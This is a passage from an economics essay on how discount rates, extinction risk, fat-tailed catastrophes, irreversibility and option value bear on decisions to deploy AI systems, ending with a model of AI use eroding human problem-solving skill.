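To use people's own discount rate, a government has to find out what it is. In experiments, researchers typically ask people to choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum later. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined many such experiments and found an average rate of 80% a year. They attribute much of this to researchers' tendency to leave out estimates below zero, which look like mistakes, but keep estimates that are too high by just as much. Correcting for this selective reporting lowers their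 average to 33%.

At a discount rate of 33%, compounded yearly, a harm of 100 units in 50 years counts for less than 0.0001 units today. Users would deploy the AI system even if the harm were 70 million units. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that macroeconomic models typically use a rate of about 5%. They suggest that individual preferences may not add up in any simple way to those of an economy. Either rate would favour deployment when the harm is 100 units, but someone who appeals to revealed preference can't treat 5% and 33% as the same preference.

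The experimental rate also depends on what researchers ask and whom they ask. Matousek and colleagues found that people were less patient about health than about money, and more patient about losses. Laboratory experiments gave higher rates than field experiments, and students were less patient than mixed groups. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no systematic difference. A harm to health decades from now involves both health and a loss, so the first finding suggests a higher discount rate for it and the second suggests a lower one.

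Part of the 33% probably isn't pure time preference. Consider a woman who can't borrow and expects her income to rise by 25% next year. If her ρ is 3% and η is 1, the Ramsey rule gives her a consumption discount rate of about 25%, because money is worth much more to her now than in a year. An experimenter who ignored her circumstances would record her as very impatient. Matousek and colleagues think limits on borrowing play an important part in these experiments.

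Present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards, may explain another part. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimate that any delay reduces the weight on money to 0.938 and the weight on other rewards to 0.750, before ordinary discounting. If someone then discounts at 3% a year, a non-monetary reward a year away has a weight of 0.728, equivalent to a discount rate of 32%. Over 50 years, the same person's average rate is only 3.6%. For money, the one-year rate would be 9%, so present bias can't account for the whole 33%. But it makes a rate measured over one year a poor guide to how people weigh a harm 50 years away.

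Market interest rates avoid some of these problems because they reflect what people do with their own savings, but they leave out anyone who can't borrow. In an extreme example that Caplin and Leahy take from Iván Werning, nobody may borrow, so nobody can lend, and the interest rate has to fall until people with temporarily high incomes stop wanting to save. People with temporarily low incomes would pay a higher rate if they could get a loan. The average discount rate in the population is therefore higher than the market rate, and a planner who gave everyone's preferences equal weight would discount public projects more steeply than the market does.

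Suppose a saver requires a 5% return and a woman who can't borrow requires 25%. A project that takes 100 units from each now and gives each 110 next year beats the market return but makes her worse off. The government could instead borrow all 200 units from the saver and repay him 210, leaving her 10 of the project's 220 units without her giving up anything. Caplin and Leahy point out that this takes little more than selling government bonds, since only savers will buy them. Her high rate is therefore a reason to raise the money from someone else, and the project only has to return more than 5%.

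## When the future harm is a catastrophe

The compensation fund in the previous section can't help after extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect from it. A planner therefore has to decide directly how much welfare extinction would destroy, and her answer depends heavily on her discount rate. Death also gives users a reason to discount that a planner doesn't share.

### Mortality and the discount rate

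Growiec and Prettner work out how steeply people would discount if they had no pure time preference and cared about timing only because they, or humanity, might not survive. A selfish person enjoys a benefit in year t only if she has escaped both the individual death risk m and the extinction risk M until then. The chance of that is (1 − m)^t(1 − M)^t, so she discounts at roughly m + M. A planner responsible for a population of constant size discounts at M, because births replace deaths and somebody will enjoy the benefit unless humanity has ended. (When they add up the lifetime welfare of everyone ever born, the planner's rate settles at M only in the long run.)

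Suppose that humanity's annual risk of extinction, M, is 0.1% and each person's annual risk of dying from anything else, m, is 1.25%. A benefit of one unit of welfare every year, forever, is then worth 1/0.0135, or 74 units, to the selfish person and 1/0.001, or 1,000 units, to the planner, even though neither is impatient. The model gives everyone the same death risk at every age, so each person expects to live about 80 more years if humanity survives. The gap would be wider for a real 60-year-old, who has fewer years left.

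Over 50 years the gap is smaller. In the running example, a selfish user who would suffer the harm herself counts it at 50.9, and the planner counts it at 95.1. The benefit is 50, so mortality alone brings the user very close to deploying the system.

The gap also depends on how selfish users are. If a parent values her descendants' welfare as highly as her own and her family's size stays constant, she discounts at M, as the planner does. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary view in which descendants matter only for the genes they carry. A child has about half of a parent's genes, so births offset only part of the loss from deaths, and the discount rate lies between M and m + M.

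If the population grows, a planner who cares about total welfare subtracts the growth rate from M. With growth of 0.2% a year and M at 0.1%, each later year would count for more than the one before, and the total would have no limit. A planner who cares about average welfare at each date discounts at rate M however the population changes.

### What avoiding extinction is worth

Now add pure time preference back in, and suppose that people's welfare is constant at u a year for as long as humanity survives. Welfare t years away has a weight of e^(−ρt) for time and a chance of e^(−Mt) of occurring at all, so it counts for ue^(−(ρ+M)t). Adding this up over all future years gives

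u/(ρ + M)

With M at 0.1%, Stern's allowance for extinction, humanity's future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at ρ = 0 and 32 years at ρ = 3%, where a year means the welfare of everyone alive for a year. Removing a one-off 1% chance of extinction saves a hundredth of that, which is 10 years at ρ = 0 and 0.32 years at ρ = 3%. The patient planner (ρ = 0) should therefore accept a sacrifice as large as a decade of humanity's welfare to remove the risk. Her valuation is 31 times the impatient planner's, compared with only about 4 times for the harm in 50 years.

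Most of those 1,000 years belong to people who don't exist yet. The formula counts their absence as a loss, just as it would count the early death of someone alive. If only existing people count, the planner has to add the individual death risk to the denominator, because each of them would have died eventually, and the future is then worth u/(ρ + m + M). The table gives the value of removing the 1% chance in each case, in years of present welfare.

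| ρ | Everyone counts, including people not yet born | Only existing people count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| 1.5% | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 3% | 0.32 | 0.23 |

At 3%, it hardly matters whether unborn people count. If they don't count, lowering ρ from 3% to zero multiplies the value by about 3 instead of 31. So the enormous value of avoiding extinction requires both a low discount rate and the view that it is a loss if future people never live. Someone who accepts only one of these will get a much smaller number. It is still a large number by ordinary standards, since 0.74 years is almost nine months of everyone's welfare for a risk of 1%. (If the average living person has 45 years left, the undiscounted figure is 0.45 years, or about five months.)

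The strict view that only existing people count is hard to accept, because it also ignores the suffering of someone who will certainly be born next year. A milder version counts everyone who will live whatever the planner does, but not the lives that extinction would prevent. A planner who holds this version can set ρ to zero, give the AI system's delayed harm nearly its full weight, and still value removing the 1% chance at 0.74 years. She already agrees with Sidgwick that the date of people's happiness doesn't matter, so his argument gives her no reason to change her mind. Her difficulty is that large policies change who is born, so few of the people who live in the distant future would have lived whatever she did.

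*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) compares several ways for a planner to deal with changes in population. DICE, a widely used climate model, adds up total welfare, so every additional life worth living counts as an improvement. This leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. Other models use average welfare, so a catastrophe that killed half of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before would not count as a loss.

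Millner prefers a third approach, in which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive critical level. If that level were 20% of present welfare, each future year would contribute 80% as much as before, and the 10 years in the table would become 8. This change is modest, but the approach has the uncomfortable implication that extinction would count as an improvement if future people had lives worth living but their welfare fell below the critical level.

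### Does greater risk weaken the case for prevention?

Growiec and Prettner conclude from their discount rates that, paradoxically, people make extinction more likely when they learn that it is more likely than they thought. M rises, so they discount the future more steeply and care less about long-term investments, including investments in preventing extinction. The paper offers this as one explanation of why societies neglect risks from AI, pandemics and climate change.

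The formula seems to support them. At ρ = 0, removing a one-off 1% chance of extinction is worth 10 years if M is 0.1% and only 1 year if M is 1%. But in this comparison M is the risk that remains after the planner has acted. Their model doesn't include a decision about prevention, so it doesn't separate a risk that the planner could remove from one that she has to accept. The next table separates them, for a planner who doesn't discount and can permanently remove part of the yearly risk. The last three columns are in years of present welfare.

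| Yearly risk she must accept | Yearly risk she can remove | Value of the future before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91 | 1,000 | 909 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91 | 100 | 9 |

Total risk is 1.1% in both of the last two rows, but prevention is worth 100 times as much in one as in the other. A greater risk strengthens the case for prevention if the planner can remove that risk, and weakens the case if she can't. A planner who learns that AI is more dangerous than she thought, and who knows of a measure that would make it safe, has more reason to pay for that measure and less reason to pay for protection against asteroids.

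Growiec and Prettner mention an exception of this kind, accepting that people might support an intervention, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI, if they believed it would lower the extinction risk. They present this as the only way out of the paradox, but the exception covers every preventive measure that a planner expects to work well. The paradox is more convincing as a description of people who accept that the danger is real but doubt that anything will help. The paradox also applies to other long-term projects, such as planting forests, which lose value if nobody will be there to benefit.

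How long the remaining risk lasts also matters. If M is 1% forever, the future is worth 100 years to a planner who doesn't discount. If M is 1% for the next 50 years and 0.1% after that, it is worth 646 years, because humanity has a 61% chance of reaching the safer period. At ρ = 3%, the two futures are worth 25 and 26 years, so users have little need to know which is right. A planner who lowers ρ to zero therefore makes her decision depend on a guess about risks many decades from now. Growiec and Prettner point out that beliefs about extinction risk are highly speculative, because extinction can happen only once and hasn't happened yet.

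### Harms with no upper limit

A catastrophe could also leave survivors who have almost nothing. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that such outcomes could matter more than the discount rate. He called his main result the "dismal theorem".

In a simplified example, η is 2 and the welfare of someone who consumes c is −1/c, where today's consumption is 1. Her welfare is −1 today, −10 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, −100 if it falls to a hundredth, and so on. Suppose a fall to a tenth has a probability of 1%, a fall to a hundredth 0.1%, a fall to a thousandth 0.01%, and so on without end. Each further step is ten times less likely and about ten times worse, so each adds about 0.1 to the expected harm, which therefore has no upper limit. If each step were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, the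 total would be only about 0.1.

Discounting makes each step smaller, but the sum still grows without limit. At 3% a year, a catastrophe 200 years away counts for 0.25% of its size, so each step adds 0.00025 instead of 0.1.

A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argues that ignorance produces fat tails. Suppose the growth of consumption over the next two centuries follows a bell curve of unknown width. Economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they have to allow for the possibility that it is much greater than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, which has a fat tail. The theorem itself is about the value today of one extra unit of consumption that people are certain to receive in the future. This value grows without limit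 because the unit might arrive when people have almost nothing. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough to prevent this.

Weitzman's main example was the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He drew on 22 studies, allowed for gases that warming would release from the soil, and put the chance of more than 10°C at about 5% and of more than 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and thought the uncertainty was a reason to take them more seriously.

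William Nordhaus, one of the theorem's main critics, points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that a fat tail isn't enough by itself, because the result also depends on how quickly welfare falls as people become poorer. In the example above, the same probabilities give a finite total if η is 1.5. He also found that the tail of past collapses in consumption wasn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. But this evidence is weak for an unprecedented danger, since no historical record includes a collapse that killed everyone.

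His best objection is to treating harm as infinite when consumption falls to zero. If it is, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would end all consumption, even if the chance of a collision is one in 10²⁰. No society behaves like this, and few people think one should.

Millner reviews the debate and agrees that this is where the theorem is vulnerable. He finds two other lines of criticism less convincing:

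- Some economists argue that an infinite value on the first unit saved for the future means only that society should save something. Once people have a secure reserve, another unit is no longer infinitely valuable. Millner replies that no climate policy offers a secure reserve. If policy can't thin the tail of possible temperatures, and damage rises with the square of warming, as in Nordhaus's own model, expected harm is still unlimited for any η above 1.5.
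- Others argue that physics limits warming by any given date, because a climate that will eventually become extremely hot also takes extremely long to warm up. Millner accepts that this may be true, but some possible temperature would reduce consumption to zero, since people can't live at the boiling point of blood. If η is at least 1, any chance of reaching it makes the expected harm infinite, even without a fat tail.

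If the worst outcome is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, expected harm is finite. Millner adds that events with small enough probabilities then have no effect on which policy a planner should choose. However, the planner's valuation could be infinite even if each person's is finite. Suppose one person in ten thinks total collapse is ten times as bad as most people do, one in a hundred thinks it is a hundred times as bad, and so on. Each group adds the same amount to the planner's sum. But a population of ten billion can contain only about ten such groups, so the sum is finite, though the most fearful people have great influence over it.

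### How bad is the worst outcome?

Weitzman thought the problem remains even without the infinity. Replying to his critics, he wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the details of the model (Weitzman 2011). In the original article he had set a minimum level of consumption, which limits how bad a catastrophe can be. He based it on a number, λ, that measures how much extra consumption people would want for accepting a small risk of catastrophe. With λ = 100, they would want about 1% more consumption to accept a risk of one in 10,000, which is roughly how people value the risk of their own death. λ for civilisation as a whole is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

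In his example, with η = 2 and λ = 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Weitzman concludes that the debate about discounting "may be secondary" to the debate about how bad catastrophes could be. But this example involves no discounting. Suppose people pay now to avoid a catastrophe in t years. If d is the weight on welfare at that date, e^(−ρt), the largest share of consumption they would pay, w, satisfies

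1/(1 − w) = 1 + 0.005λd

| λ | 50 years away, ρ = 0.1% | 50 years away, ρ = 3% | 200 years away, ρ = 0.1% | 200 years away, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 10% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 53% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 92% | 98% | 11% |

For a catastrophe in 50 years, Weitzman's claim holds up fairly well. With λ = 100 and ρ = 3%, users would pay 10%. Raising λ tenfold increases this to 53%, whereas lowering ρ to 0.1% increases it only to 32%. Over 200 years, which is about the horizon he had in mind, the discount rate matters much more. Users with a ρ of 3% would pay 11% if λ were 10,000, but a planner with a ρ of 0.1% would already pay 29% if λ were 100. λ would have to be 330 times as high to have the same effect as the lower discount rate. Weitzman was aware of the tension between a catastrophe becoming negligible at any given λ if it is far enough away and dominating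 the decision at any given date if λ is high enough.

The two debates are also hard to separate when the harm is extinction. One reason to think extinction is worse than eight billion individual deaths is that it would also prevent all later lives, but those lives add little to the total when the discount rate ρ is high. A planner who chooses a high λ because of future generations has therefore already assumed a low ρ.

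### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman names about half a dozen other possible disasters, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and suggests that each may deserve its own analysis. But Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that separate analyses can give the wrong answer, because preventing one catastrophe on this scale may cost so much that it changes how much people can afford to spend on preventing the next.

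In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. With η = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40% of their consumption, both now and at that date, to avert one of them. They would give up 60% to avert both, not 80%, because sacrifices hurt more as people become poorer. If there were only one catastrophe, they would give up 33% to avert it. The second raises this to 40% because it would leave people poorer, making the consumption they save by averting the first more valuable.

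Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each passes a separate cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. But welfare on the model's scale is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert only one. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the rest can also be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting one of three catastrophes has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost, yet the best policy is to avert only the other two.

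These interactions matter only if the costs are large or if there are many smaller ones. In the two-catastrophe example, society should avert both if each costs less than a third of consumption to avert. If the catastrophes are 50 years away and people discount at 3%, they would give up only 24% of consumption to avert one, so they should avert neither if each costs 35%. A planner who discounts at 0.1% would still avert one at that cost. A lower rate raises the value of averting every distant catastrophe, so a patient planner is more likely to find that she can't afford to avert every one that looks worthwhile.

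With extinction risks, testing each project separately can lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting projects that are worth doing together. Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors poorer, so preventing further losses becomes more valuable, whereas a risk of extinction shortens the expected future, so removing other risks becomes less valuable. Suppose humanity faces ten separate extinction risks of 0.1% a year each, and a planner who doesn't discount can remove nine of them, giving up a total of 20 years of present welfare for each. Removing just one raises the value of the future from 100 years to 111, a gain of 11, so each of the nine fails when tested separately. Removing all nine means giving up 180 years but raises the value of the future to 1,000, a gain of 900.

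## When the harm cannot be undone

Extinction is both catastrophic and irreversible, but many harms are only one or the other. If a company paves over the last habitat of a rare beetle, nobody can bring the beetle back, though few people would call the loss a catastrophe. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives the example of schools that might be unable to stop using language models even after finding that they harm learning. A depression that halves incomes for ten years is a catastrophe, but an economy can recover from it.

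Every past harm is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can give people back the ten bad years. A decision about the future should therefore depend on whether people could still stop the harm once they learned about it. If they could, a mistake does only the harm that happens before they notice. If they couldn't, it may be better to wait until they know more, even if the possible harm is far from catastrophic.

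### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, and nobody knows yet how much people will value the land in its natural state, but they will know more later. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for leaving the land alone for now, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. (Arrow and Fisher's own term was quasi-option value, since economists already used the shorter one for a concept based on dislike of risk.)

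Suppose deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 10 units of welfare in the present period. In the next period, it has a 70% chance of bringing a benefit of 20 and a 30% chance of causing a harm of 40. Nobody can withdraw the system once it is in use, but a government that waits one period will find out which outcome to expect.

Deploying now brings 10 units in the first period and an average of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40, or 2 units, in the second, so it is worth 10 + 2β. A government that waits gives up the first 10 units but can then choose to deploy only if the news is good, which is worth 0.7 × 20β, or 14β. Waiting is better when 14β is more than 10 + 2β, which requires a β above 0.83. The table compares a user with a β of 0.6 and a planner with a β of 0.95.

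| | Deploy now | Wait | Deploy now, if withdrawal is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, β = 0.6 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| Planner, β = 0.95 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 23.3 |

The user deploys and the planner waits, although both expect the system to do more good than harm. If they could withdraw it after bad news, deploying now would be worth 10 + 14β. Waiting would be worth 14β, so both would deploy now whatever the value of β.

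These discount factors apply to a whole period, which may be much longer than a year. If a period lasts 17 years, the users' β of 0.6 corresponds to a discount rate of 3% a year, and the planner's 0.95 to 0.3%. If the answer came within six years and the payoffs were the same, users who discount at 3% a year would wait too. So a disagreement between users and a planner may depend as much on how fast they can learn as on how patient they are.

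Waiting is like an investment because the government gives up 10 units now to avoid a 30% chance of losing 40 later, an expected loss of 12. The option value is 12β, or 7.2 units for the user and 11.4 for the planner. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that treats the decision as now or never omits the option value, so a government relying on it would approve the system because 10 + 2β is positive.

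More information never makes an irreversible choice more attractive if the choice is all or nothing. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Someone who has committed herself can't use what she learns afterward, so the value of committing doesn't depend on how much she will learn. If she waits, she can use the information or ignore it, so having more of it can't make her worse off. In the example, deploying now is worth 10 + 2β however much the government will learn, while waiting is worth 2β if it will learn nothing and 14β if it will learn everything. Deploying can still be the better choice, as it is for the user in the table by her own ranking.

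### When waiting does not help

In its guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In the example from earlier sections, with a benefit of 50 now and a harm of 100 in 50 years, the harm is certain. A planner therefore has no reason to wait for more information and only has to decide how much weight to give the harm.

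For waiting to help, what people learn must also be able to change the decision. If the worse outcome in the two-period example were a benefit of 5 instead of a harm of 40, the government would deploy regardless of what it learned, so waiting would only lose 10 units.

Even useful evidence may not arrive in time, and people may be able to withdraw the system after all. If p is the chance that the government learns the truth by the next period, and q is the separate chance that withdrawal is impossible, the option value falls from 12β to 12pqβ. Waiting is right only if this exceeds 10. With p, q and β all at 0.95 it is 10.3, so waiting is barely right. If any one of the three is below 0.83, the planner should deploy even if the other two are 1. For example, a planner who doesn't discount should deploy if she sees only an 80% chance of learning the truth by the next period. The margin is narrow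 because the average harm avoided, 12 units, is only slightly more than the 10 units given up.

In other cases, people learn only by using the technology. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed it. If the government can find out what the AI system does only by deploying it, waiting is worth 2β and deploying is worth 10 + 2β, so waiting is never right. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a similar assumption, that learning requires deployment, to argue for faster adoption.

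A small trial may be better than either choice. Suppose a tenth of the population uses the system in the first period, which is enough to show whether it is harmful. The trial yields 1 unit now. Next period, everyone gets the system if it proves safe, and if it proves harmful, the harm is 4 instead of 40. The trial is therefore worth 1 + 12.8β. That is 13.2 for the planner, who would get 11.9 from full deployment, and 8.7 for the user, who would get 11.2. But a trial can't reveal a harm that appears only when nearly everyone uses the system, such as mass unemployment.

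Delay can also cause permanent harm. If the AI system would save lives in the first period, learning later that it is safe won't bring back the people who died while the government waited. A rule against irreversible acts can't settle such a case, because waiting is irreversible too. The calculation above already counts part of this harm, since a government that waits permanently loses the first 10 units. But the people who die also miss any benefits the system would have brought them later. If their absence lowers the good outcome from 20 to 17, waiting is worth 11.9β, which is less than the 10 + 2β from deploying at once for every β up to 1. Even a planner who doesn't discount should then deploy at once.

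Investment in preventing a harm can also be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposite reasons for caution about climate change. A government may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary and has no other use.

To see how the second reason can outweigh the first, suppose there is a 30% chance of a climate loss of 40 units next period. Equipment costing 10 units would prevent all of the loss if built now, but only half if built next period. At β = 0.95, building now is worth 0.3 × 40 × 0.95 − 10, or 1.4. A planner who expects to learn nothing should build now, because later the equipment would still cost 10 but prevent an expected loss of only 6. A planner who will know next period whether the loss is coming should wait, because she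 can then build only if she has to. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (20 − 10) × 0.95, or 2.85. The prospect of learning has made her less cautious, and she would wait even if she didn't discount at all.

### Choosing how much

Many decisions about long-term harm are about amounts, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for roads, which can't be turned back into farmland. The more she expects to learn about what people will need later, the less she should pave now. Arrow and Fisher reached the same conclusion.

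In this example, today's paving affects later welfare only by limiting how much farmland the later planner can keep. Today's carbon dioxide emissions also make people worse off later by causing warming. How much people sacrifice today then depends on how well off they expect to be. People who will know more later have less reason to sacrifice now, because they can expect to make better use of what they have.

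Suppose a society doesn't discount the future and divides a fixed amount between consuming now and saving for the next period. It can invest its savings in two projects. One will double the money and the other will halve it, and each is equally likely to be the good one. If the society won't learn which is which before it invests, it should split its savings equally, which returns 1.25 for each unit saved. If it will learn, it can put all its savings into the good project and get back 2 for each unit. The share it should save depends on η, the curvature of utility.

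| η | Share saved if it will learn nothing | Share saved if it will learn which project is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 47% | 41% |

When η is below 1, people are willing to consume unevenly over time, so they save more to earn the better return. When η is above 1, they prefer to spread the gain over both periods, so they consume more now. Epstein found the same pattern in a three-period model of saving.

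Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply this reasoning to a substance that builds up and may turn out to be toxic. They ask whether people should use less of it today because better science may be coming, as the "precautionary principle" in some environmental treaties seems to imply. Leaving irreversibility aside, their answer depends on whether people's prudence, which measures how much they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their risk aversion. For someone with a constant η who consumes c, prudence is (1 + η)/c and risk aversion is η/c, so the condition holds only if η is below 1.

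The published values of η quoted in the first section run from 1 to 2. At those values, expecting to know more later is not in itself a reason to pollute less now, and above 1 it is a reason to pollute more. Irreversibility is a reason to pollute less. In simulations by Gollier and colleagues with logarithmic utility (η = 1), learning has no effect on today's use if people can remove the substance later. If they can't, the prospect of learning lowers today's use, as long as it will reveal enough. With a less curved utility function, the two effects reinforce each other, and expecting to learn more cuts today's use from 10 to 4 without irreversibility and to less than 2 with it. With a more curved one, the effects conflict, and today's use can rise or fall.

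Global warming may be a case where they conflict. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions for deciding which direction learning shifts the choice. Ulph and Ulph had to derive a new condition for when learning justifies lower emissions. According to Gollier and colleagues, their work shows that learning can sometimes justify higher emissions.

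Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the argument for keeping options open holds more widely than these results suggest. They point out that a result may still hold when a condition that would guarantee it fails. They also argue that it isn't always obvious which choice keeps more options open. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm has to order its machines before it knows the price of its product, and learning sometimes makes it order more. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. If workers can't easily replace machines, having more machines widens that range, so ordering more is the flexible choice.

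Narain and colleagues accept that the savings example is a real exception but consider it a special case, because economists normally value an investment by adding up its discounted benefits. This seems right for a road or a nature reserve, which is too small to change people's overall wealth. It is less convincing for climate change or a technology that transforms the economy, where the value of extra consumption depends on how the decision turns out and economists usually assume an η of 1 or more. They also use simulations to show that the exception comes from people's reluctance to shift consumption over time, not from their dislike of risk. This distinction doesn't help a planner who uses the Ramsey rule, since η stands for both in her model.

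### What a lower rate adds

For an all-or-nothing decision, irreversibility can justify waiting without any difference in discount rates. If the possible harm in the two-period example were 80 instead of 40, the user, with her own β of 0.6, would value deploying now at 4 units and waiting at 8.4, so she would wait even though deploying has a positive expected value. A planner who wants her to be more careful would only have to tell her what she could learn by waiting.

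With a harm of 40, the user would not wait, because she values the option at 7.2 units and would give up 10 to keep it. Replacing her β with the planner's adds 4.2 units, which raises the option's value to 11.4, just enough to justify waiting. But the lower rate changes the decision only if the government might learn something by waiting. If it will learn nothing, deploying now is better by 10 units at every β, and patience makes the system look slightly better because its expected effect in the second period is positive.

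The example also assumes that users bear the whole harm. If they bear only a tenth of it, they expect to save only 1.2β by waiting, so they deploy even if they don't discount at all. So an economist who sees users rush into an irreversible decision can't conclude that they are impatient.

It is better to allow for irreversible harm by calculating the option value directly, and to choose ρ on other grounds. Parfit and Cowen give similar advice about uncertain forecasts. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) reports that, under certain conditions, including option value has the same effect as lowering the discount rate on future benefits, so a government that did both to allow for irreversible harm would count it twice. The two-period example doesn't meet those conditions, because no discount rate would lead a planner who ignored learning to wait. A lower rate would also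 apply to easily reversible projects, which have no option value to allow for.

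## AI adoption when users undervalue lasting harm

In the two-period example, the AI system turned out either harmful or safe, and the type of harm didn't matter. Economists have begun to model particular harms from AI, such as lost human skill, disasters that some industries can't back out of, and races between developers. In these models, users or developers usually adopt more AI than a planner would, but mostly because they ignore harm to others. In several cases, a more patient planner would want more AI.

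### How AI use can erode ability

In Battu's model, people maintain their ability to solve unfamiliar problems by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems themselves, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. An AI system that supplies the answer saves them this effort but also deprives them of practice.

Battu measures ability (z), exploration (s) and AI use (a) on scales from 0 to 1. In his illustration, s is 0.85 without AI and falls to 0.25 at full use, so s = 0.85 − 0.6a. Ability then changes at the rate

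4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the ability people rebuild by exploring, and the second is what they lose through lack of practice. The z² means rebuilding slows sharply when little ability is left. Battu's reason is that people need mentors, working routines and some existing competence to learn from.

For each amount of AI use, there are two levels at which ability stays constant. Ability settles at the higher level unless it starts below the lower one, in which case it falls towards zero.

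| AI use (a) | Ability settles at | Ability collapses if it starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Above 0.583 | – | Any level |

The two levels meet when a reaches 0.583. Above that tipping point, people lose ability faster than they can rebuild it, no matter how much they start with.

Cutting AI use after people have lost ability may not restore it. If ability has fallen to 0.25, cutting use to 0.5 is not enough, because ability must be above 0.29 to recover at that level of use. Cutting use to zero would still work. Once ability is below 0.05, even a complete ban fails, and recovery also requires measures such as apprenticeships or retraining. The loss from a brief period above the tipping point can still be reversed. If people who never explored would lose ability at 10% a year, full AI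 use would take about 50 years to lower it from 0.95 to below 0.05.

The collapse depends on the assumption that rebuilding becomes much harder as ability falls. If the formula had √z in place of z², full AI use would lower ability from 0.96 to 0.48, and ability would recover by itself once people stopped using AI. Battu acknowledges that ability recovers smoothly under weaker versions of this assumption, and he didn't estimate any of his numbers from data. So the model describes how a permanent loss could happen, but gives no evidence that it will.

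Such a loss could also go unnoticed for a long time, because people need the ability mainly when circumstances change. Battu describes workers whose routine suits present conditions and who must cross a barrier to reach a better one. Their rate of success falls roughly exponentially with 1/z, where z is their ability. For a barrier of 2 on the model's scale, halving ability from 0.95 cuts the rate of successful switches to about an eighth, even if output on familiar tasks looks unchanged.

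### Why users adopt too much

In Battu's illustration, users and society get the same immediate benefit from AI, but the value of ability, which he sets at z², has a weight of 0.035 for users and 0.58 for society. With these figures, users choose full use, well past the tipping point. The planner chooses a usage level of about 0.47, where ability settles at about 0.75. By the planner's measure, full use is worth 1.04 and her choice is worth 1.20.

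The users' weight is 6% of the planner's, which could reflect impatience, externality or both. Suppose users discount at 3% a year and the planner at 0.1%. If the ability will matter in 50 years, discounting alone reduces the users' weight to 23% of the planner's, so a 6% weight implies that they bear about 26% of the loss themselves. If it will matter in 20 years, discounting reduces their weight to 56%, which implies that they bear about 11% of the loss. Users behave the same way in both cases because their overall weight is the same.

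The two cases need different corrections, however. With Battu's figures, users stay below the tipping point only if their weight is at least 0.27. In the 20-year case, making them bear the whole loss raises their weight to 0.32, so correcting the externality is enough. In the 50-year case, it raises their weight only to 0.14, and they still choose full use. Giving them the planner's discount rate instead would raise it to 0.15, also too little, so the planner would have to correct both the externality and the discount rate.

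Some AI systems may lead people to explore more, such as those that ask for the user's own diagnosis before giving an answer or offer several competing hypotheses. If full use of such a system raised s from 0.85 to 0.95, ability would settle at 0.99 instead of 0.95, and users who undervalue ability would have too little reason to adopt it. The same system may also help an expert explore but replace a beginner's efforts. A planner therefore has to find out how a system affects exploration before she can say whether patience is a reason for less use or more.

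### Does AI use reduce unaided skill?

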